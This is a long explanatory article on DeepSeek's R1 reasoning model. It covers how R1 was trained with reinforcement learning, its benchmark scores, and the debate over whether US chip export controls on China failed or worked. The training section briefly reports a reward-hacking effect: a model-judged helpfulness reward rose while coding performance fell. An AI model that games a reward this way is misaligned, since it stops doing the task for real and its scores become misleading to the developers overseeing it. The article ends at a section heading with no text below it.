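# How the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 was interpreted

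## The release of DeepSeek R1 and the week that followed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a large language model, on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This improves its results in mathematics, programming and science. The US company OpenAI had brought this kind of model to the public four months earlier with o1, and R1 came close to o1 on several standard tests. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, so anyone with enough hardware could download the model's trained parameters and run it, whereas OpenAI did not publish o1's weights.

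By 27 January, DeepSeek's app led Apple's US download chart and shares in chip companies were falling. Investors, officials, AI companies and commentators drew opposite conclusions from the release, though most argued from the same facts about the company, its training methods and the chips it could buy.

### A hedge fund's AI laboratory

High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, funded DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, set up DeepSeek as a separate company in July 2023 and is its chief executive. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traced this history in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. High-Flyer used machine learning to predict markets, which required graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also train language models. By Liang's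 account, the fund went from a single GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, according to the *Financial Times*, it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on sale, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, owned that many.

So DeepSeek started with hardware, a research budget and no need to please outside investors. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in July 2024, when he named the ban on advanced chips as the problem. CSIS also credits the fund with passing on engineering skill. High-frequency traders compete over billionths of a second, and their engineers specialize in making chips and the networks between them run faster. Training a large model benefits from the same skill, and people at leading US laboratories told CSIS that they also recruit from trading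 firms.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

R1 began as another model, V3, which DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024. Like every large language model, V3 went through pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Software splits a large amount of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. After trillions of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text, and its parameters encode grammar, facts and a good deal of worked mathematics and code. It does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

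DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the network into many smaller parts and sends each token to a few of them, which saves most of the computing that using the whole network would take. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, compares the parts to specialists in subjects such as maths or coding. Real models rarely divide the work so neatly, because training determines which part handles which token. The same analysis traces the design to a Google translation model of 2020, the French model Mixtral and a paper that DeepSeek published in January 2024.

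DeepSeek ran the pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in under two months. It put the computing cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, which excludes research, failed runs, staff and the purchase of the chips.

Two more stages turned the pretrained model into the V3 that people could chat with. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, receives a score for each, and learns to give more answers like the ones that scored well. For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, the pretrained model, and applied reinforcement learning in a different way.

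### How reinforcement learning made R1

DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, as *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. The company trained V3-Base on math problems with definite results, coding tasks with tests, and logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The prompt asked the model only to reason first and then answer, with each part between its own markers. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for following this format. During this training, DeepSeek did not show the model worked solutions or grade its reasoning.

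For every problem the model wrote 16 attempts. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of attempt *i*, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage, which determines how strongly and in which direction the attempt changes the parameters. Suppose that all 16 attempts keep to the format, four reach the right answer and earn 1 point, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is nearly +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large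 effect on training. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the attempts provide no signal for training. The algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer. Words of self-correction such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and surged after step 8,000.

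Guo and colleagues call this self-evolution and attribute the longer reasoning solely to the model's own adaptation. But they also report that engineers doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and they credit this change with a jump in both length and accuracy. V3-Base's pretraining text also held a large amount of mathematics and code with the working written out, which they say gave the model plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Even with these qualifications, it is striking that a check on the final answer was enough to draw out long, self-correcting solutions.

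R1-Zero was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, was hard to read, and did badly outside problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base in four stages:

1. Engineers fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked solutions in a readable, conversational style.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, and added a reward for staying in one language.
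3. They had the resulting model generate many solutions, kept the best, mixed them with ordinary non-reasoning examples and fine-tuned on the mixture. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its writers later extended to cover R1, puts the mixture at about 800,000 samples.
4. They ran reinforcement learning again, this time on requests of every kind. Where no rule could check an answer, separate models trained to judge helpfulness and safety supplied the reward.

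The order matters because a model trained on another model's judgements can learn to score higher without getting better. In one DeepSeek experiment, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the general requests and their model-judged rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The readable examples also lowered performance at first. After the first stage, the AIME score was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's, and the later stages raised it to 79.8%.

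DeepSeek also made six smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It fine-tuned existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's solutions.

On release day, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". The table compares scores from Guo and colleagues. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates competitors with a system similar to chess ratings.

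| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% correct) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA (% correct) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |

DeepSeek copied o1's figures from OpenAI's reports instead of running o1, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. Small gaps therefore mean little. R1's lead of 0.6 points on the 30-problem AIME set amounts to a fifth of one problem. The claim of parity holds for contest mathematics and contest programming. It is weaker for science, where o1 led by about eight questions out of 198, and it fails for recall of obscure facts, which SimpleQA tests and on which R1 scored 30.1% and o1 47.0%. Much of the excitement among researchers came from R1's improvement over V3, as a further stage of training raised the share of AIME problems solved from two in five to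 four in five.

### What the chips do, and which ones Washington barred

A model's parameters are stored in large grids of numbers, and training consists almost entirely of multiplying such grids together, first to make a prediction and then to work out how each parameter should change. A GPU performs thousands of these multiplications at once. Even so, V3's final run took 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or 318 years on a single H800. Thousands of chips must therefore share the job, and since each holds only part of the model, they must exchange partial results at every step. A chip's usefulness for training depends on both its processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it passes data to other chips, because a chip does no work while it waits for data.

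Chips matter after pretraining too. During R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's GPUs had to generate millions of attempted answers, some tens of thousands of tokens long. Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes chips, and a reasoning model needs more per question because it writes so much before answering.

US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, target these properties. The first round, on 7 October 2022, barred chips that exceeded limits on processing power and interconnect speed, including Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, which was about to ship. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017. According to CSIS, they also assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under the limits.

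Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty sections after manufacture. By blowing some of them, Nvidia slowed the A100's interconnect without reducing its processing power, and the resulting chip, the A800, was legal to sell in China. The H800, a version of the H100 with a slower interconnect, followed after a modest redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood by December 2022 that these chips defeated the purpose of its export controls, but it did not bar the A800, the H800 and comparable chips until the second round of controls in October 2023. In the year between the two rounds, Nvidia's sales to China passed $9 billion, including chips with little use in AI. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a weaker chip of the same generation as the H100.

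More rules followed in the last weeks of the Biden administration. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of standalone high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, and tightened the limits on chipmaking tools. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1 appeared, it announced the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to most of the world. The framework also capped the quantities that a middle tier of countries, including Singapore, could buy, partly to stop chips reaching China through third parties. It still allowed sales of the H20 to China, and it gave companies until May to comply, so it cannot have affected R1.

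DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. From the first week, people disputed what other chips it owned and whether it held any barred ones.

### From 26 December to 27 January

Specialists had noticed DeepSeek before R1. The company had previewed a reasoning model on its website in November 2024. When it released V3 on 26 December, DeepSeek (2024) called the model its "biggest leap forward yet" and published the weights and a technical report that included the cost of the final training run. The same day Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, compared V3 with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest open model. V3 had taken 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, about an eleventh of Llama's 30.8 million, and looked like a stronger model. Before R1 was out, the AI newsletter The Batch wrote in *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights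 Ante* that if around $5 million was now enough to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, more teams could train one and the cost of competing with the largest companies might fall dramatically.

On 15 January DeepSeek (2025) announced a free phone app. It ran on V3 and had a "Deep-Think" mode, which gave users access to R1 from 20 January. At the time, OpenAI offered o1 only to paying subscribers.

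R1 came out on Monday 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use and distillation. It charged developers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens to use the model through its API. VentureBeat pointed out that o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. By 24 January R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on one ranking of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. That ranking corrects for length and formatting, so that models don't gain an advantage by merely looking thorough.

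R1 drew wider attention on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of its market value. By then DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT to become the most-downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store. DeepSeek had outages and restricted new registrations. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks a shortage of computing capacity is a far more likely cause.

Attention peaked a week after the release, and a month after the publication of the cost figure that featured in so much of the coverage. US markets were closed for a public holiday on 20 January, then traded for four days with R1's paper, scores and prices public before the large fall on 27 January. The model had not changed in that time, but millions of people had tried the app, its place in the chart had become news, and many investors and politicians were hearing of the company for the first time. ChatGPT later retook the lead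 in the app rankings, and Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss.

Some commentators in that first week called DeepSeek's results a fabrication, part of a Chinese propaganda effort. That position did not last, because researchers at US universities soon reproduced parts of the work. Most of the lasting disagreement took the model as real and turned on what followed from it:

1. Had US export controls failed, given that a Chinese company had come so close to the best US models in spite of them? Or were they working, on a company whose own chief executive named chips as his main constraint?
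2. Did R1 run ahead of the existing pace of progress? Methods had been improving for years in ways that lowered the computing needed for a given level of ability, a trend that researchers call algorithmic progress. Some saw R1 as a break in that trend and some as a point on it. Others saw mainly catch-up, meaning that DeepSeek had reached a level that OpenAI had already shown to be possible.
3. Would cheaper AI reduce the demand for chips, as many early commentators supposed, or would it open up so many new uses that total demand would grow?
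4. Should the United States treat a near-equal Chinese competitor as a reason to race harder, or as a reason to seek agreement with China? And should US companies publish their own models as DeepSeek had done?

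## Whether US chip export controls had failed or were working

US officials said the chip controls were meant to protect national security and keep the United States ahead in technology. Lizzi C. Lee, an economist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, cited those aims at the start of an essay in The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, on 26 January 2025. Neither aim specifies how good a Chinese model would have to be for the policy to have failed, so people who agreed on most of the facts about R1 could reach opposite conclusions. Two of the fullest arguments appeared on 29 January. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a commentary arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US AI company Anthropic, argued that the controls were working and that R1 had made them more important.

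### How scarcity might have helped DeepSeek

Lee, in *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions*, warned that the controls risked accelerating Chinese innovation, and Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) describes how. American AI companies had assumed that more computing is always better, and Amazon and Meta were putting billions of dollars into data centres on that assumption. Engineers with that many chips have little reason to use them sparingly. DeepSeek's engineers could not keep adding the best hardware, so they looked for ways to train a good model with less of it and published what they found in the V3 report. Other Chinese companies work under the same limits and will probably make similar discoveries.

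In this view, the worst damage to the United States comes later. Brookings considers it inevitable that China will eventually make its own leading chips. Chinese companies would then have plentiful computing power as well as the efficient methods they learned when it was scarce.

DeepSeek's engineering fits the first half of this story. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst cited by CSIS, pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with a slow interconnect, such as the H800. Most AI programmers rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, but DeepSeek's engineers also wrote some instructions in a lower-level language called PTX. This gave them finer control over memory and the mixture of experts, though few teams attempt it because it is so difficult. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that limits on computing "likely catalysed some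 of these innovations".

The Diplomat's *DeepSeek Reflects Both the Success and Failure of US Tech Containment* (2025) extends the argument from research to everyday use. An efficient model runs on modest hardware, which often matters more than a top benchmark score to a Chinese company adding AI to an ordinary service. By pushing engineers towards efficiency, the controls may have sped up the adoption of AI across the Chinese economy, an area of competition where the United States has no clear advantage.

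Brookings also criticised the controls for reasons that did not depend on DeepSeek. Smugglers ran a busy black market in restricted chips, Chinese companies could use chips without possessing them by renting computing in data centres abroad, and broad rules cost US companies foreign sales. These criticisms would stand even if DeepSeek had used more computing than it disclosed. The argument from scarcity would be weaker in that case, and the commentary makes that argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

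### Huang and the Chinese market

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also called the policy a failure, citing its effects on chips more than on models. Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) transcribes his answers to questions at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration to 50%, with Chinese suppliers taking the rest. By his account, Nvidia had to sell weaker chips in China at lower prices and lost a great deal of revenue, yet "nothing changed" because Chinese researchers used Chinese chips when they could not get enough of Nvidia's. He added that the restrictions had given Chinese chipmakers new energy and government support.

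Huang saw DeepSeek as an example of what the United States stood to lose. He estimated that half of the world's AI researchers were in China, and he expected them to build excellent models whatever the US government did. He wanted them to build on Nvidia's hardware, as DeepSeek had. He guessed that the Chinese market would be worth about $50 billion the following year and would bring jobs and tax revenue to the United States.

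News reports differed on what he had condemned. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025), a Reuters story, applied the word "failure" to the worldwide AI Diffusion Framework. In the transcript he is discussing restrictions on sales to China, and every figure he gives concerns China, so the word is better read more broadly, as covering those restrictions too.

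Huang had a large stake in the answer. A month earlier, the US government had required a licence to export the H20 to China, and Nvidia had written down its inventory by $5.5 billion (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). His figures may be right, but they measure Nvidia's position in China, which a policy of withholding chips from China was bound to hurt. Although Huang cited a smaller share of the Chinese market, that market had grown so much that Nvidia's sales there rose from about $9 billion between the first two rounds of controls to $17 billion, by CSIS's figure, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

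Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, also describes earlier events that complicate the 95% figure. In 2020 the Chinese electronics company Huawei was about to have an AI chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that produces Nvidia's chips. Chinese government agencies were under orders to get rid of foreign technology within three years, so Huawei had customers waiting. Then the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia kept the market. An export control had therefore created some of the dominance that Huang regretted losing.

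### Amodei's argument

Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that when training becomes cheaper, companies use the savings to train better models. Researchers have found that a model improves smoothly as its developer uses more computing for training, a regularity they call a scaling law. In Amodei's invented example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If somebody finds a method that halves the cost of every result, the 40% model costs $5 million. A company with $10 million could save the other $5 million, but in Amodei's experience companies spend the full amount on a better model, because the added capability is worth far more to them than the money.

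By his figures, the company with more chips stays ahead even when costs fall. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points, so halving the cost adds about 6 (20 × log<sub>10</sub> 2). The company spending $10 million rises from 40% to 46% and the one spending $100 million from 60% to 66%, so if both adopt the new method, they remain 20 points apart. DeepSeek had published its methods, and according to CSIS US companies were already applying them. The calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in spending keeps adding 20 points. On a test with a maximum score, the leader's gains eventually shrink and the follower narrows the gap, so the argument applies to abilities that present tests don't measure.

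Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build. DeepSeek's savings did not change this estimate, because he had already assumed that costs would fall at about that rate. He was certain that several US companies would have the chips, but thought Chinese companies would have them only if they could import them. He considered Huawei's Ascend chips substantially worse than Nvidia's and doubted that Huawei could make enough. He concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

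Amodei wrote that if China gets the chips, the world becomes bipolar, with both the United States and China having AI powerful enough to cause extremely rapid advances in science and technology. Even with equal AI, he argued, China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its industrial strength it might take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything". If China does not get the chips, the world is unipolar, and for a time only the United States and its allies have such systems. Because AI can help to build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one, though he wrote that this was unclear. He also said that the purpose of the controls was to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should share in the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

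A lead in chips secures a lead in models only if rivals don't steal or copy the models. In his CSIS report, Allen doubts that US companies will prevent this, given how often Chinese companies have obtained Western technology by espionage and how readily one developer can train on another's outputs. But a company that steals or copies a model still needs data centres to run it for millions of users. Allen therefore sees the advantage moving from secret model weights to the physical stock of computing hardware. This supports Amodei's case for controls but weakens his picture of a world in which China lacks the models, since China might have them but be unable to use them as widely.

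DeepSeek had plainly obtained enough chips, but Amodei argued that the controls could still prevent purchases on a much larger scale. Press reports, which he could not confirm, said DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, at a cost of about $1 billion. At the same price of $20,000 a chip, a million chips would cost $20 billion. He thought the controls were never designed to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide a billion dollars of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide ten billion, and a million chips are hard to move physically.

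Amodei's argument answers the claim that one Chinese success proves the controls useless, but it is weaker as a forecast, because China had already obtained chips in bulk without smuggling them. In October 2024, three months before Amodei wrote, reports revealed that TSMC had been manufacturing AI chips for Huawei. Government officials later told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to order more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from TSMC. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip at the time, uses two.

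Amodei also read DeepSeek's reported mixture of chips as evidence that the controls were "working and adapting". Some were H800s bought before Washington barred them, some were H20s, which were still legal, and some were probably smuggled H100s. He reasoned that without the controls DeepSeek would have had only H100s. That is true, but it is weaker evidence that the controls were working than he suggests. The tech news site The Information reported that there was effectively no large-scale smuggling into China while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because the legal chips were good enough. A company might well own few H100s for the same reason.

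### A sound aim and badly drawn rules

A group between these positions thought the policy was right but had been poorly executed at first. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was the first of them to publish, on 28 January. *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (Ball, 2025) argued that export controls were never likely to stop a particular Chinese company from reaching a particular score. Ball reasoned that reinforcement learning for reasoning is an algorithm that takes little computing in its early stages, so a good team can discover it, and a discovery cannot be put under export control. He thought DeepSeek had probably also learned from other companies' models, since V3 often described itself as a product of OpenAI.

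The controls could still limit how widely China used its AI models. Ball argued that a country gains productivity and military strength by running models for millions of people, and gains little just from having built one. He compared computing power to energy, saying that having more almost never hurts. The Diplomat predicted the opposite, that scarcity would lead to models cheap enough to spread everywhere. Both effects are real, since an efficient model needs fewer chips per user and the controls leave China with fewer chips. The one early observation supports Ball's view, if CSIS is right that DeepSeek restricted registrations because it lacked computing power.

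*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, adds an argument about timing. Washington's October 2023 limit was set at roughly the level of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every two or three years, and the next one, Blackwell, had only begun to reach customers in January 2025, so American companies had barely started to pull away. The chips that Chinese companies had stockpiled would also age and need replacing. China had just announced a plan to invest one trillion yuan, about $139 billion, in AI data centres. If Washington lifted the controls then, it argues, Chinese buyers would spend the money on Nvidia's best products, prices would rise for American buyers, and the two countries' positions could reverse.

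In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued that if the Commerce Department had barred the H800 promptly, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which they rated at 6.7 times less computational performance than the H100. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in two months. At that ratio, it would have needed nearly 14,000 H20s to finish in the same time, or more than a year with the same number of chips. A prompt ban would have made V3 much harder to build but might not have prevented it, since SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s.

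Allen's report, published in March 2025, supports controls and is severe about the officials who ran them. (CSIS itself takes no policy positions, as Allen reminded a congressional committee, so the judgements are his.) He faults the year-long delay over the H800, and two later lapses may have mattered more:

- **Huawei's orders at TSMC.** Two million dies are enough for a million Ascend 910Cs. About a quarter fail when Huawei assembles the parts, which leaves roughly 750,000. DeepSeek reportedly found that each has about 60% of an H100's performance when running a finished model, so the stockpile equals some 450,000 H100s for that purpose, though it is much less use for training.
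- **Memory chips.** In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington planned to bar sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Huawei used the months before the December rule to buy at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung.

Allen concluded that the controls could succeed only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from offering a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He thought both would be exceedingly difficult. He estimated that even extremely aggressive controls could give the United States a lead of no more than a year or two.

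### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek better

RAND, Allen and the Foundation for American Innovation all disputed the argument that chip scarcity had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. In overlapping replies, they argued that everyone in the industry tries to economise, that US companies also produce small, cheap models, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before DeepSeek or the controls existed. Allen found it odd to credit the controls with making companies do something they already had every financial reason to do.

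A shortage of chips also limits discovery. RAND compares developing a model to a chemical experiment in which researchers try and discard many mixtures before finding the right one. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. If a shortage of computing power produced better research, small startups would lead the field instead of companies that have spent over $500 million on chips. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that necessity led DeepSeek to clever techniques, but doubts that anyone would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing power to become more inventive. With abundant computing power, American researchers could work on different problems, and one result was the reasoning model that DeepSeek set out to match.

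Judging the controls also means comparing China in January 2025 with a China that had free access to chips, which nobody can observe. Allen notes that before the controls, Chinese firms produced more AI patents than American firms and nearly as many highly cited papers, and spent almost as much on data centres. He thinks that without the controls, China might have been ahead by January 2025. Liang's account supports this view, since he said Chinese companies had to use two to four times the computing power to get the same results.

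This remark creates a difficulty for some of those who quote Liang's complaint about the chip ban against Brookings, because a defender of the controls can argue either that DeepSeek was short of chips or that it was not, but should not argue both. Ball and RAND describe the H800 as a match for the H100, and Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than US companies. If they are right, there was too little scarcity to explain DeepSeek's ingenuity, but the controls had not yet done much either. If Liang is right, the controls were already hampering DeepSeek a great deal, and Brookings can attribute the inventions to a real constraint.

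The evidence supports a modest version of the Brookings thesis, that export controls steered DeepSeek towards particular efficiencies, above all ways of coping with slow connections between chips. Allen accepts this much. Neither Brookings nor Lee offers evidence beyond R1's existence for the much stronger claim that the controls left China's AI better off on balance.

Allen also argued that Nvidia had been unable to make enough chips for its customers since 2022, so each one sold to China would have meant one fewer for a buyer elsewhere, usually in the United States. Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take more of their money for chips. Allen's argument about lost sales works well for the years of shortage and for chips that anyone could use, but it does not account for the $5.5 billion write-down, which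 concerned H20s that Nvidia had already made for China.

The critics' argument that the controls spurred Chinese chipmaking is harder to dismiss. Huang said that the restrictions had given Chinese suppliers a protected market and political backing, and Allen's own reporting documents how quickly they were moving. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading 2,000 companies towards more than 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. A later Lawfare essay argues that tighter controls strengthen the system they are meant to disrupt, because companies short of resources have more reason to align with Beijing's priorities. However, SMIC had been producing chips of the relevant 7-nanometre class since July 2021, more than a year before the Biden administration's first round of controls. China's drive for self-sufficiency clearly predates the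 controls, but how much they added to it remains in dispute.

### Four ideas of success

Much of the disagreement comes from different answers to the question that the official aims left open. The table lists the main answers and the conclusion each would have led to about R1 when it came out.

| What the controls should do | What would count as failure | Who reasoned this way | Verdict on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
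| Keep every Chinese company well short of the best US models | One strong Chinese model | Observers who took R1 itself as proof of failure | Failure |
| Slow China's AI progress | A China at least as advanced as it would have been with free access to chips | Brookings, RAND, CSIS | Depends on a comparison nobody can observe |
| Limit China's total computing in later years | Chinese companies with enough good chips to build and run the most powerful AI | Amodei, Ball, Foundation for American Innovation | Too early to tell |
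| Keep the world, China included, building on American chips | A lost Chinese market and strong Chinese rivals to Nvidia | Huang | Nearly irrelevant |

Ball noted that some observers had expected more than two years of controls to leave Chinese AI companies far behind, and concluded from R1 that the controls had failed. None of the defenders discussed here judged the controls by that test. Allen thought they could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. *Deepseek* (May 2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the controls had "only delayed, not stopped" Chinese innovation in the AI supply chain and that Washington would have to reassess its strategy. The two findings are much the same, but Allen counted the delay as the benefit of the controls, while RUSI presents it as their shortcoming.

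Brookings and Allen reach different conclusions about the same factual question, whether the controls made China move faster or slower, so better evidence on how DeepSeek worked could change either view. Huang judges the controls by a different standard. Even if they succeeded completely on Amodei's terms, and Chinese companies never got more than a fraction of the computing available in the United States, Huang could still call the policy a failure, because Nvidia would have lost its second-largest market and Chinese chipmakers would have their home customers to themselves.

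Amodei's test, whether China would be able to get millions of chips in 2026 to 2027, usefully specifies a date and a number, but a count of chips cannot decide the issue without some measure of what the chips can do. Allen replied that China probably would be able to get millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. He did not regard this as the end of the policy, because Ascends were far worse for training and their software was immature. A test set in the future also lets supporters of the controls respond to each new Chinese model by saying that the controls have not yet had time to work, as the Foundation for American Innovation said of R1. That was reasonable in January 2025, given when the H800 rule took effect, but it becomes less so with every year that passes.

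### What each side wanted done, and what they said later

Brookings called for a "more rational approach" to chip controls and thought the United States should try to stay ahead of China through domestic investment and innovation-friendly regulation, instead of trying to hold it back. The Hinrich Foundation (2025), which studies trade, emphasised that DeepSeek had not necessarily evaded the rules, since it had used chips that complied with them. If so, better enforcement alone would not have stopped it.

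Supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson. Amodei, RAND and the Foundation for American Innovation all wanted Washington to start by barring exports of the H20. RAND argued that the chip's fast memory made it well suited to running reasoning models, and that allowing its sale undercut the separate ban on memory chips. They also wanted better enforcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls on all kinds of goods, had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. RAND asked for more technical staff. The Foundation for American Innovation wanted a scheme to reward or protect whistleblowers, technology to verify where a chip is, and a law covering remote use of chips abroad. Allen warned that the worst policy was to regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement, because it brought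 nearly all of the drawbacks and none of the benefits.

They agreed less about the Diffusion Framework. RAND credited it with addressing smuggling and Chinese-run data centres abroad. Ball feared that its complexity would make Chinese hardware more attractive to countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, a concern close to Huang's. The Foundation for American Innovation preferred narrower measures aimed at China.

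In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, as supporters of the controls had asked, and about a month later Huang was protesting the resulting loss. His view had hardened by 3 December 2025, when he spoke at a public event recorded in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said people had predicted that China's AI industry would suffer if Nvidia left, and that this "absolutely has not happened". By then China had also turned against Nvidia's chips, and he joked that his was the first company to be banned by both sides. He compared the situation to 5G, where Huawei, isolated by foreign policy, had a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large on them, and exported its equipment to much of the world. He expected the same with AI chips. He also put the United States several generations ahead in chips and about six months ahead in the best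 models, which supporters of the controls could cite in their favour.

Amodei did not change his opinion of the policy either. At Davos on 20 January 2026, exactly a year after R1 came out, he called it "crazy" to sell China the H200, a more powerful version of the H100 whose sale there the Trump administration was moving to allow. He said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

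Anthropic's stated goal did shift. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead over Chinese laboratories by 2028. In the favourable scenario, China reaches the American abilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. That is a more limited goal than a world in which only the United States and its allies have such systems, and it is roughly the most that Allen had said anyone could realistically expect. The paper also attributes much of Chinese models' continued closeness to distillation, on which Amodei had declined to take a position in January 2025. It also cites smuggled chips and rented computing in South-East Asia.

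Anthropic has so many explanations available that it can credit a wide gap to the controls and attribute a narrow one to loopholes. But the paper also cites a forecast that could turn out wrong. Based on the two companies' plans, it has Huawei producing 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huang had told his audience in December that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the West's grew by 20% to 30%, and that at such rates China would soon catch up. Those rates describe whole industries, and even if they held for AI chips, a producer that started at 4% would need about seven years to draw level. The two also disagreed about the near term, since Huang expected China's chipmakers to gain on Nvidia while Anthropic expected Huawei's share to halve in a year.

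## Whether R1 was a breakthrough, an expected step, a copy or hype

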